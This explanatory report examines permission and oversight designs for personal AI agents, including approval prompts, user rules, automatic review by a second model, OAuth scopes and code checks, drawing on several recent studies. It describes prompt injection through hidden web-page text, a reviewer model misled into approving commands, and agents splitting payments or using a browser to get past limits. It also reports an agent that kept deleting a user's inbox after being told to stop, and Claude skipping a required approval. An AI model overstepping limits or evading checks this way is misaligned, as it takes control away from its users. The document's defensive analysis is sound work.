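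| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read the log or switch it off. |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this to early research on remotely controlling undersea vehicles. ARC grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. It adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as separate from the agent's capability. The same model with the same tools can work at any of the five levels of autonomy. So a company can release a more capable model without letting it ask users fewer questions.

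Asking takes less effort from the user at the fourth level than at the third, so c is smaller. A consultant has to think about an open question, such as what kind of food to have, while an approver can answer a finished proposal with a tap. But d may be smaller too, because it is easy to approve a reasonable-looking booking without checking the date. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an open problem at the fourth level. They also point out that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably recognise which ones are consequential.

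One agent can work at several levels at once, so assigning a single level to the whole product can hide differences between its actions. Muse asked for approval before every purchase, which made its user an approver. But once Robb had allowed it to send messages, he was closer to an observer of his sale.

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. A tester would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then gradually add help from a user until it succeeded often enough. This would measure how much help the agent needs to finish, but not whether it stops at the points where a user would want a say. An agent that completed every booking by paying every deposit without asking could be rated highly autonomous.

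### Does asking less make people feel less in control?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people did not feel most in control of an agent that asked about everything. Their experiment, reported in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, involved 450 people in the United States.

Each participant wrote down real information about themselves, including three things they wouldn't want the other people in the conversation to know, such as a medical appointment or credit card debt. An agent then took part in a group chat in their name, either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a discussion of a family trip with two relatives. Software played the colleagues and relatives, largely from a script.

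The researchers varied how independently the agent worked. In one version, the participant had to approve or edit each message. In another, the agent sent everything itself and the participant could only watch. In the third, which the researchers call *risk-contingent*, the agent held a message for approval if a second model detected sensitive information in it, and sent the rest itself. The researchers also varied whether the agent could use everything the participant had written, only the parts that were not sensitive, or nothing. They randomly assigned 50 people to each of the nine combinations.

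People with the risk-contingent agent felt more in control than those who approved every message, by an estimated 0.48 on a measure based on five-point questions (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). They also reported less concern about privacy, by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, and more trust, by 0.49. Privacy concern, trust and willingness to use the agent did not differ significantly between people whose agent always worked alone and those whose agent always asked. The baseline for all of these estimates is an agent with full access to the participant's information.

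Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people and shift responsibility onto them, while a question at a risky moment gives them something to decide. If so, asking less often can make each question more useful, and a rule with a fixed d can't account for that.

However, the survey measured whether participants felt in control, based on whether they believed they could control who got access to their personal information and how the agent used it. Effective control means that the user can notice a bad action and stop it. The study's nearest measure of this was whether people realised afterwards that the agent's messages had contained something sensitive. Among those whose agents had full access and had leaked at least one item, 68% of the risk-contingent group realised it, compared with 62% of those who had approved every message and 58% of those who could only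 watch.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as better oversight, but the evidence is thin. With 50 people in each group, the gap between 68% and 62% is three people. The study's estimate of the difference is 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.24, so the true difference could easily be zero or negative. More than a third of the people who had just approved every message, and could have edited any of them, didn't realise that one had revealed something they had asked to keep private.

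The experiment also favored the risk-contingent agent. The researchers replaced participants in that group who never received a correct warning, so everyone who remained had received at least one. Of the 2,250 messages across all the chats, the detector missed 61 that gave something away, and people who experienced a miss generally reported less trust. The main results held when the researchers excluded everyone who had encountered a detector error. But an agent that asks only at risky moments won't ask when it fails to detect the risk, and a user who feels in control may have less reason to look for what it missed.

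### What people do as they gain experience

A 15-minute experiment can't show how people treat an agent after months of use. The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, an agent for writing software. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

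Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step beforehand to watching and stepping in as users gain experience. That fits both trends, but people who disliked working this way may also have stopped before their 750th session. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some ability to detect when it is likely to be wrong. Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

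These are mostly programmers at work. They can often read what the agent is doing as it works, and software tools keep old versions of the code, so many mistakes are easy to undo. Someone whose agent negotiates with a buyer while they are out can't interrupt in the same way. In a broader sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but almost half of the sample was software engineering. One of Anthropic's examples of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer, and an agent that runs someone's inbox does that sort of thing routinely.

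The figures also depend on what the company sets as the default. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that it matters whether the developer, the company deploying the agent or the user decides how much the agent does on its own. A company that takes a share of each purchase, as Meta plans to do with Muse, has its own reason to prefer that the agent ask fewer questions before a sale. When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started with an automatic check instead, so a user who gives the agent more freedom may now only be keeping the default.

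## Approving each action, setting rules in advance, or leaving it to a model

Suppose the agent arranging dinner with Ana plans four steps: reading the user's calendar, writing to Ana, paying the restaurant a $40 deposit, and searching a year of old messages to learn what Ana eats. The user's request covers the first two and perhaps the deposit, but not the search.

Under *per-action approval*, the agent stops before each step and the user allows or refuses it. The user gets four prompts about one dinner. Three are for steps the user would expect, and the fourth, about the old messages, looks much like the others.

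Under *standing rules*, the user decides in advance about classes of actions. She might choose "allow" for sending messages, "ask" for spending money and "never" for reading private messages. The agent then writes to Ana, asks before paying the deposit and cannot search private messages, so the user gets only one prompt. But she chose "allow" without any particular message in mind, and the rule also covers a message to her boss.

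Under *automatic review*, a second model receives the request and the proposed step, and either lets the step run or sends it to the user. It would probably let the agent read the calendar and write to Ana, but send the deposit and the search to the user. The user doesn't have to set anything up, but if the second model wrongly lets a step run, she finds out only afterwards, if at all.

A fourth design *predicts the user's answer*. If the user has approved three small deposits and once refused a search of her old messages, the model pays the next small deposit and skips the next such search without asking her. Automatic review also leaves the decision to a model, but the reviewing model checks whether the step fits the request, while the predicting model checks whether it resembles what the user has allowed before. If a user always buys travel insurance but didn't mention it this time, the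 reviewing model should hold the purchase and the predicting model would make it.

### How dots combine rules with a check

Products tend to mix these designs. The 2025 ChatGPT agent requested permission before what OpenAI called "actions of consequence". According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, users of the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser, can write their own instructions, including "approval checkpoints", and the agent also pauses on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching.

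Dots give the user more to decide. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what the dot can do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences for how the dot takes action, and a separate check before the dot acts. A rule that lets a dot act without asking is a standing authorisation, although OpenAI uses the word "preferences". OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also lists access and permissions separately from the review and approval of actions.

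OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of when a dot should wait for approval. The dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve". It checks the policy unasked because doing so commits the user to nothing, but it needs approval for the refund request, which goes to the shop in the user's name.

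A rule covers a class of actions and a check examines one action at a time, so each can catch something the other misses. Suppose a user lets an agent send messages without asking, and the agent is about to give a stranger her home address. A check that compares the message only with her rule would let it through, but one that compares it with her original request, to sell a keyboard, may stop it.

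Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, normally works inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do only limited damage, and it needs approval for anything outside. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second model took over those approvals. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The second model reviews the other 720, approves 713 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals Codex finds a safer way to carry on, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted a user for all 720.

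Trębacz and colleagues use a separate model whose only job is to decide whether an action should run, because the main model is trained to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The separate model refused 90.3% of a set of invented overeager actions, such as irreversible operations and unintended data transfers. But testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security.

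The same arrangement would spare the user of a personal agent fewer approvals. Codex can do more than nine tenths of its work in the sandbox, where nobody has to approve it, but a message to Ana can't be sandboxed because it takes effect as soon as the agent sends it.

### Yan's comparison of three designs

In August 2026, Yan compared per-action approval, automatic review and standing rules on everyday tasks (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The analysis covers 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening.

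The day's goals required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride and replying to a dinner host. The other seven were overreach because nobody had asked for them, though some might be useful. The assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, read recent bank transactions and read private messages.

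One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For the automatic-review group, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action before the study began. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Yan assigned each action to a category in advance, so the results leave out the mistakes a model makes when sorting real tools.

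| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection against overreach. After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than people with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). That is about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person than with approval of every action, and about one more than with automatic review.

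Refusing every action would also prevent all overreach, so Yan checked whether the assistant could still complete the actions a task required. It completed 94.1% of them under per-action approval and 96.9% under automatic review. Completion was also high under users' own rules, where "never" rules stopped only 11 of 385 required actions.

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time, because people also had to write them. The estimated saving over per-action approval was 13 seconds, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The saving should grow over weeks, since people write the rules once and the rules keep reducing the number of prompts.

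The 53.9% figure for automatic review overstates how much overreach that design would block in use. In the study, the reviewing model sent every case of overreach to the participant, so any that went through had a person's approval. Reviewing models in use miss some cases. If the study's model had caught 90.3% of them, as the Codex reviewer did on its invented cases, and people had answered their prompts the same way, the share of overreach blocked would have dropped to about 49%.

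### Why people's own rules protected them least

The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules, but 114 of them were "ask", which settled nothing in advance. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

The seven unrequested actions came up 245 times in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. Users were prompted about the remaining 199 and approved 133. In total, 148 unrequested actions ran, and users had approved nine tenths of them when prompted. Only two of the 35 participants blocked every unrequested action, either by refusing it when prompted or by ruling it out in advance.

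The other two groups also got prompts about these actions and approved far fewer of them. Four of the seven actions show the range. For the group with its own rules, the percentages cover only people whose rule was "ask", because nobody else in that group saw a prompt.

| Unrequested action | Approved: per-action approval | Approved: automatic review | Approved: users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
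| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

This difference in approvals accounts for the whole gap. If the people with their own rules had approved their 199 prompts at the per-action group's 40% rate, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. The rules themselves did no harm, but for some reason people were readier to approve prompts after writing their own rules.

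Selection could explain part of this, because people who chose "never" for private data got no prompts about it, and those who did get prompts were more open to giving access. But selection can't explain all of it. Of the 35 people in the group, 17 let the assistant read their private messages when it asked, and two more had allowed it in advance. Even with the people who chose "never" counted in the total, that is 54%, compared with 35% under per-action approval and 43% under automatic review.

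Yan's data don't show what else contributed to the result. People who had just written rules may have taken each prompt as a sign that the rules were working, and so trusted the proposed action. Or the set-up screen, with its four categories, may have made spending money and reading private data look like a normal part of the assistant's job. Both explanations are guesses, and an experiment that varied the set-up screen could test them.

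Before the simulated day, everyone answered two sample questions in each category, such as whether the assistant should pay a small necessary fee and whether it should buy an optional extra. When people in the rules group gave different answers to the two, they usually chose "ask" as their rule (53 of 66 cases). One rule had to cover both situations, and neither "allow" nor "never" suited both. But many people hesitated to set a firm rule even when their answers agreed. Of the 22 cases in which someone had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, only half led to the matching rule.

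Private data is the clearest case. Both private-data actions in the script were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking any legitimate action. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known what the script contained, and someone who expects to need the assistant's help with a bank statement next month has a reason not to rule out access to private data.

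### Is an approved action still overreach?

When a user reads a prompt, understands it and says yes, the agent has express authority for that action, whatever the original request was. A person who agrees to $12 of travel insurance may want the insurance. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which suggests that they saw it as help. The share of overreach blocked is therefore an imperfect measure of protection, because it counts every welcome suggestion as a failure.

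Yan also compared outcomes with the preferences participants had stated earlier, and the designs differed little. Outcomes matched those preferences 75.2% of the time under per-action approval and 74.1% under automatic review. The estimated match rate with users' own rules was 3.3 points lower than with automatic review, but the confidence interval runs from 10.8 points lower to 4.2 points higher. The main reason to write rules is to have the agent follow one's preferences, but people who wrote them were no more likely than the others to get what they had said they wanted.

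Participants' earlier answers also give some reason to doubt the approvals. In the rules group, 56 of the prompts about overreach were for actions that the same person had said a few minutes earlier the assistant should never take. People approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the actual case, since a $25 lounge pass before an early flight is more tempting than "an optional add-on or pass you didn't ask for". Others may have tapped "allow" without much thought, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

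Zhang and colleagues found that people felt more in control of an agent that asked only at risky moments. In Yan's study, participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the others. They felt just as much in control in the group that let the most overreach through, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a design protects people.

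### How far to trust the result

Participants in the study had nothing to lose, since the assistant was a script and the bank account was imaginary. They earned $10 for about 11 minutes. People might guard their real messages more closely than invented ones, or they might be more careless on a busy day with a real trip ahead of them.

The script also included far more overreach than a decent product would. Seven actions in 18 went beyond the task, enough to keep a participant alert. If only one in 200 did, a user could approve prompts for weeks without seeing a bad one, and would have less reason to read the next one.

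Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was smaller. People who sign up later can differ from those who sign up first, but the late recruits can't have created the gap between the groups, because it was larger before they joined. Among the original 94 participants, the rules group, then only 16 people, blocked 25 points less overreach than the per-action group and 19 points less than the automatic-review group.

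It is fairly safe to say that these rules protected people less than approving every action did. They probably also protected people less than automatic review did, but this is not established. Running several statistical tests makes it more likely that one will show a difference by luck, so researchers usually require stronger evidence from each test. After a strict correction of this kind, the difference from per-action approval was still significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from automatic review fell just short (p = 0.068, where the usual limit is 0.05).

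The study tested only one kind of rule, based on four very broad categories. "Ask me before spending money" applies equally to a bus ticket and a sofa. More people might have committed to rules that specified an amount or a recipient, such as "allow up to $20" or "allow messages to my sister", though these would have taken longer to write.

### Predicting the user's answer

If people won't commit to rules and don't read prompts carefully, a model could try to learn from their past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a system for one kind of decision, whether an agent may pass the user's data to an outside tool. For example, a tool that books a domestic flight needs the user's name and date of birth, but it may also request a passport number, which it doesn't need.

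The researchers first collected decisions from 205 people through a website that asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Participants decided which data the assistant could share in invented situations in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. They were warned that a tool might be malicious or dishonestly collect more data than it needed. Their answers depended on the situation, the type of data and how much they cared about privacy. Within one kind of situation, each person was fairly consistent, and participants often agreed with each other.

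The prediction system uses both patterns. A language model takes the person's earlier decisions as examples and predicts how they would decide a new case. A second method, *collaborative filtering*, finds people who have made similar choices and uses their answers, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. Together, the two methods let the system handle types of data that are new to it, which matters for agents because nobody can list in advance everything a tool might request.

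The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only high-confidence predictions, but this left a substantial share of the decisions without a prediction. With no history of the person's choices, its accuracy was 66.9%, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised this by 10.8%. So a new user would get poor predictions at first and noticeably better ones within a day or two.

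An agent that makes ten such decisions a day would get about ten a week wrong at 85.1% accuracy, and about four a week even if it had high confidence in all of them. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some do more harm than others. If the system wrongly predicts "no", a booking fails or the agent has to ask the user. If it wrongly predicts "yes", the user's passport number ends up on a stranger's server and can't be taken back. Suppose the chance of error is 5.6% and answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention. The rule for asking then favours a prompt if it would be expected to prevent a loss of more than about $9 when the prediction is wrong. That would include sharing medical records, since few people would sell a copy of theirs for $9.

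A product could allow for this by letting the system refuse on the user's behalf but not agree, or by letting it agree to share only data that is unlikely to do harm, such as a preferred airport. Wu and colleagues studied only data sharing, so their results don't show how well anyone could predict a user's answer about a purchase or a message, where the answer may depend on the amount or the exact words.

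A model that predicts permissions can also repeat mistakes in the answers it learns from. Wu and colleagues found that participants often gave an assistant too much permission or too little. People in Yan's rules group approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. A system that learned from those approvals would approve similar actions without asking, even if many of the approvals were careless.

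### Whether a predicted "yes" is consent

Correctly predicting that a user would approve an action is not the same as getting their approval. People easily make this distinction in ordinary life. Even if a man knows that his neighbour always lends him the ladder, taking it from the shed while she is out is different from asking her. She may not mind, but she has had no chance to say that she needs it today.

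Defenders of prediction can reasonably reply that nobody consents separately to every small thing an assistant does, and that a user could agree to the predictions themselves by saying, "Answer these questions as I would, and show me what you decided." That is a real standing authorisation, and an informed one if the user has seen the error rate. It resembles the "do-it" threshold of Maes's calendar agent. On this view, the user consents by deciding to switch the system on.

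The reply works better for some predictions than for others. In the law of agency, actual authority rests on what the principal has said or done. A prediction based on the user's own past choices has at least that kind of basis. Collaborative filtering also uses other people's choices, and a stranger's willingness to share her location isn't something this user has said or done. It may be good evidence of what he would want, but it is weak as permission. Predictions also rely most on other people's choices when the user is new and has had the least chance to show what he wants.

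Once the system answers for the user, it also stops getting his answers, so it can't detect when he has changed his mind. Someone who shared his health data freely last year may feel differently after a diagnosis. It would help to show him a list of recent decisions that he could overturn, and to ask him occasionally about cases the system can already predict with high confidence, though both would take up some of the attention that the system was meant to save.

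### Would fewer or better prompts help?

The usual objection to per-action approval is *prompt fatigue*, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. There is strong evidence of this among programmers. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent prompts led some Codex users to switch to a mode with no enforced limits and others to approve commands without fully understanding them. Frequent prompts also led a sizable minority inside OpenAI to write rules that allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Matt Robb's "Allow Always" was a similar way to avoid repeated prompts.

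In Yan's study, though, the people who saw the most prompts, 18, approved the least overreach, at 40%. People who saw ten or eleven approved more. This shows that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough to make people read the remaining ones. It doesn't refute prompt fatigue, which may take weeks to set in.

Saving the prompts for doubtful cases didn't help much either. Yan told the automatic-review group that the assistant would handle whatever it judged to fit the request and ask when it was unsure. A prompt was therefore a mild warning, and seven of the ten prompts were for overreach. People in this group still approved 46% of the overreach. The warning may have been too weak, since the screen didn't show why the assistant had stopped.

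Better wording is more promising. Earlier research that Yan cites found that people overlook or misunderstand permission requests, and that security warnings have to match how non-experts think about a risk. Yan's prompts used plain language and gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved. The per-action group refused 60% of the overreach, while the testers in Anthropic's coding study had missed most of the dangerous commands. "Read your private messages" is much easier to judge than a line of code, which probably explains some of the difference. But the two studies also differ in their participants, their tasks and how often something bad came up, so comparing them can't show how much plain wording helps.

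Approval prompts that state when an action was unrequested would be worth testing. In Yan's study, the sample questions before the simulated day included this information. One described the assistant going through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open", while the later prompt mentioned only reading recent bank transactions. Some of the people who first answered "never" and then approved may have been responding to that difference. A revised prompt could read, "You didn't ask for this. Read your bank transactions to help with a trip budget?" The agent may not recognise that it has gone beyond the request, but a reviewing model might. The one in Yan's study sent the user all seven cases of overreach and only three required actions.

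Yan's other proposed remedies concern the rules. Before a user chooses "ask", the screen could show examples of actions that would trigger a prompt and estimate how often prompts would appear. After the user approves several messages to the same person, the agent could suggest a rule for that person and keep asking about everyone else. For easily reversed actions, it could start a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels.

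In the dinner example, the agent would soon stop asking about messages to Ana, put Thursday in the calendar after a few seconds' notice, and still ask before paying the deposit. Yan did not test any of these ideas. The countdown needs the most care because the agent takes silence as approval. That does little harm with a calendar entry, but a user who has left her phone in another room would not know there was anything to cancel.

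## How a permission is made to bind the agent

A rule protects the user only if something stops the agent from breaking it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was clear, but nothing outside the model enforced it.

A permission goes through up to four steps and can fail at any of them. The user *specifies* it, in words or by choosing a setting. The software *translates* it into an internal rule. Something then *enforces* that rule when the agent tries to act, and the user may later *change* the permission.

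### Following one rule through the steps

Suppose the user types "Never spend over $50 without asking." The sentence doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each purchase or each day, whether it includes delivery, or whether a $12 monthly subscription counts as $12 or $144. If the product offers only "allow", "ask" and "never" for spending, the user can't enter the $50 limit.

A model or a programmer might translate the user's sentence into "if a payment is for more than $50, stop and ask", and so settle the open questions without telling her. If she meant $50 a day, the agent will follow the wrong rule even if enforcement is flawless.

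The simplest way to enforce the rule is to write it in the document that the model reads. A good model will usually follow it, and may work out that a $48 lamp with $9 delivery is over the limit. But it may also overlook the rule in a long document, or conclude that the user would approve. A shop's web page could also contain hidden text claiming that the user has already approved the purchase. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called *prompt injection*.

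With automatic review, a second model can also add the delivery charge to the price of the lamp before the purchase goes through. But it may judge two identical cases differently, and planted text can mislead it too.

The third option is a few lines of code between the model and the payment service. If the amount is over 50, the code blocks the payment until the user approves it, whatever the model has read or concluded. The code applies this rule the same way every time, but it can check only the number it receives. It will miss the delivery charge if that arrives separately, and if the agent pays by clicking buttons on a website, there may be no number to check.

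Code that checks each payment separately can also miss when the total goes over budget. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a set of tests for such checks. In one, an adversary splits a job into many $5 payments to get around a $50 budget. In another, a payment times out and the agent tries again, which could charge the user twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two helper agents and lets each buy one.

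The remedy is to reserve part of the allowance before each purchase. If one helper is about to spend $30 on flowers, the system sets aside $30 of a $50 daily budget. A second helper that wants to buy $30 of wine then finds only $20 left and has to ask. The system must check and reserve in a single step, or both helpers could claim the same money.

Even a perfect limit doesn't show what the user wanted. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a $500 spending cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said to pay $100. Similarly, the $50 rule doesn't authorise the agent to buy $49 of wine the user didn't request.

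If the user raises the limit to $80 in December, only one number has to change in a code check, though a task already running may still use the old one. If the limit is a written instruction, the model's document may end up containing both the old and new figures. In either case, the agent must not be able to change the limit.

### What research systems and products offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 research systems that let permissions differ from user to user, and tried out five commercial agents. They sorted the designs by how much control the user has at each step. The table applies a simplified version of their scheme to the $50 rule.

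| Step | Least user control | In between | Most user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user can't state a limit | The user types the sentence or picks "ask" from a menu | The user writes a structured rule or a program |
| Translation | A model guesses a limit from the request | A model converts the user's sentence | The software uses the user's rule exactly as written |
| Enforcement | The agent is trusted to comply | A second model judges each purchase | Code checks the amount, or the user decides each time |

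Three aims recur in the research. Twelve of the 21 systems try to save the user effort by accepting plain language or predicting the rules. Eleven use rules written in a formal language, so that "over $50" has one exact meaning. Twelve enforce the rules predictably, with ordinary code or by asking the user. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims.

Their own lists don't quite support this, because one system, FORGE, appears under all three headings. Its users write rules in plain language, a model translates them into a formal language, and code enforces the result. Michael and Roesner reviewed an earlier version before FORGE came out, which may explain the mismatch. The combination is at least very rare, and none of the systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

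The products Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 tended towards one of two extremes. Some constantly asked the user for approval. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required it for every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to give it in advance. Other products let a model decide, with little explanation. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they could not set permissions for the remote browser, and the agent used that browser to open Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

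Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool, but under "Needs approval" it sometimes created an email draft without asking. Its request to the mail tool was labelled as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

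The draft was harmless, and the user's request for an email arguably gave the agent implied authority to write one. But a user who chooses "Needs approval" expects to be asked, and the only way to make sure the agent didn't skip the approval prompt was to block the tool. If a product lets a model skip the prompt, its maker should state that in the setting's description.

Most products let users edit their permissions later, while only six of the research systems clearly did, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Many researchers seem to have assumed that users give permission only once. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks on a computer, was an exception among the products. A user who had let it read or delete files in a folder couldn't withdraw that permission from the session. A new session started without the permission, but the old session still had it when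 reopened. All of this predates Muse and dots, and these products change quickly.

### Why "read and write email" is too coarse

The service an agent connects to enforces some permissions. When a user connects a Gmail account, Google issues an *access token*, a string of characters that the harness sends with each request. Each token carries one or more *scopes*, which define what its holder may do. This arrangement is called OAuth, and its main strength is that the agent cannot influence it. If the token covers only reading, Google will refuse to send a message however the agent words the request.

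The weakness is in how the services divide up their scopes. Google publishes the list for Gmail, which includes these:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Viewing messages and settings |
| gmail.send | Sending email |
| gmail.compose | Managing drafts and sending email |
| gmail.modify | Reading, composing and sending email |

Every scope on the list that lets an agent write drafts also lets it send them. A user who wants to check each message and send it herself must therefore give the agent a token that permits sending. The agent's maker can withhold a "send" tool from the model, but if that safeguard fails and the agent sends a message, Google will accept it.

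Microsoft divides mail permissions differently. One of them, which a third-party reference site describes under *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, lets an app read, change and delete everything in the mailbox but not send mail. An administrator has to approve this permission, which gives an agent much more access than it needs to save a draft to Ana.

Neither company's scopes can limit an agent to writing only to Ana. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the levels at which a system could restrict an agent to what it needs: which tools it has, whether the current step requires a tool, the details of the request (such as recipient or amount), how much data comes back, and what any helper agent receives. Scopes mostly control which tools the agent has, while many of the user's worries are about the details of its requests.

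Sharma and colleagues argue that services wouldn't solve the problem by adding narrower scopes, such as "transfer up to $500". The combinations of amount, recipient and purpose multiply quickly, and no scope written in advance can express "a quarter of my balance". A proposed extension to OAuth lets a permission include exact values, but each request would then need its own permission, which would bring back the constant prompts.

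It can even be unclear which permission is the smallest. Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the main set of Google tasks, two or more permissions were each sufficient and none was a smaller version of another. For example, an app that lists a user's accounts in Google Analytics, which counts website visitors, can use either a read-only permission that covers 73 operations across three services or an editing permission that covers 148 operations across two.

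Xu also had six leading models choose among such permissions. In 22% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a permission even though another was at least as narrow on all four measures of risk. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. That may suit a company's security staff, but someone connecting a mailbox to arrange dinner is unlikely to study the alternatives.

Sharma and colleagues propose deriving the permission from the task. Each service would read the user's request and work out which action to expect. For example, a user asks to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Citi signs a statement that the balance is $400, so Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user. In a test, the system allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered or improper requests.

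The result is impressive, but the design assumes that the user's request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. The request about dinner with Ana names no restaurant, evening or deposit, so a restaurant would have little to check a booking against. Every bank and shop involved would also have to run a language model and read the user's request.

Scopes also don't limit what an agent can do through a browser. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that agents bypass API controls when they operate websites directly. A user may connect Gmail with a read-only scope, but if the agent's browser is also signed in to her account, the agent can still click "Send" there.

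### Recognising which tools spend money

A code check on spending works only if the software can identify which tools spend money. Tools come from many developers, and their names may not make this obvious. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It uses a language model to label each tool by its consequences, then applies the user's rules to the labels. Yan tested this labelling separately from the comparison of permission designs.

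Three people first labelled 120 tools, using only each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and kept the other 100 for the test. On those 100, the model's labels for what a tool does matched the human ones exactly in 69% of cases. Agreement was 90% when only the main action had to match. A tool that both creates and deletes files could pass this looser test without its "delete" label, and a "never delete" rule wouldn't stop it.

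The model's labels matched exactly for 72.5% of all 120 tools. Simpler methods did worse, with 43.3% for keyword search and 16.7% for sorting tools into broad levels of read, write and administer, as many account scopes do.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped so little because the model's reported confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools. When Yan ran the model ten times on ten difficult tools, five of them received different action labels across runs.

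Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or risky, so a typical product might do better than 14%. But nobody in this test was trying to deceive the model with a false description. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A company could have people label its built-in tools, which is manageable for a few dozen connectors but harder for an agent like Muse that can write new ones. Labels also fail for tools that can do almost anything. For example, one label can't cover a browser's "click" tool, which may open a menu or buy a sofa.

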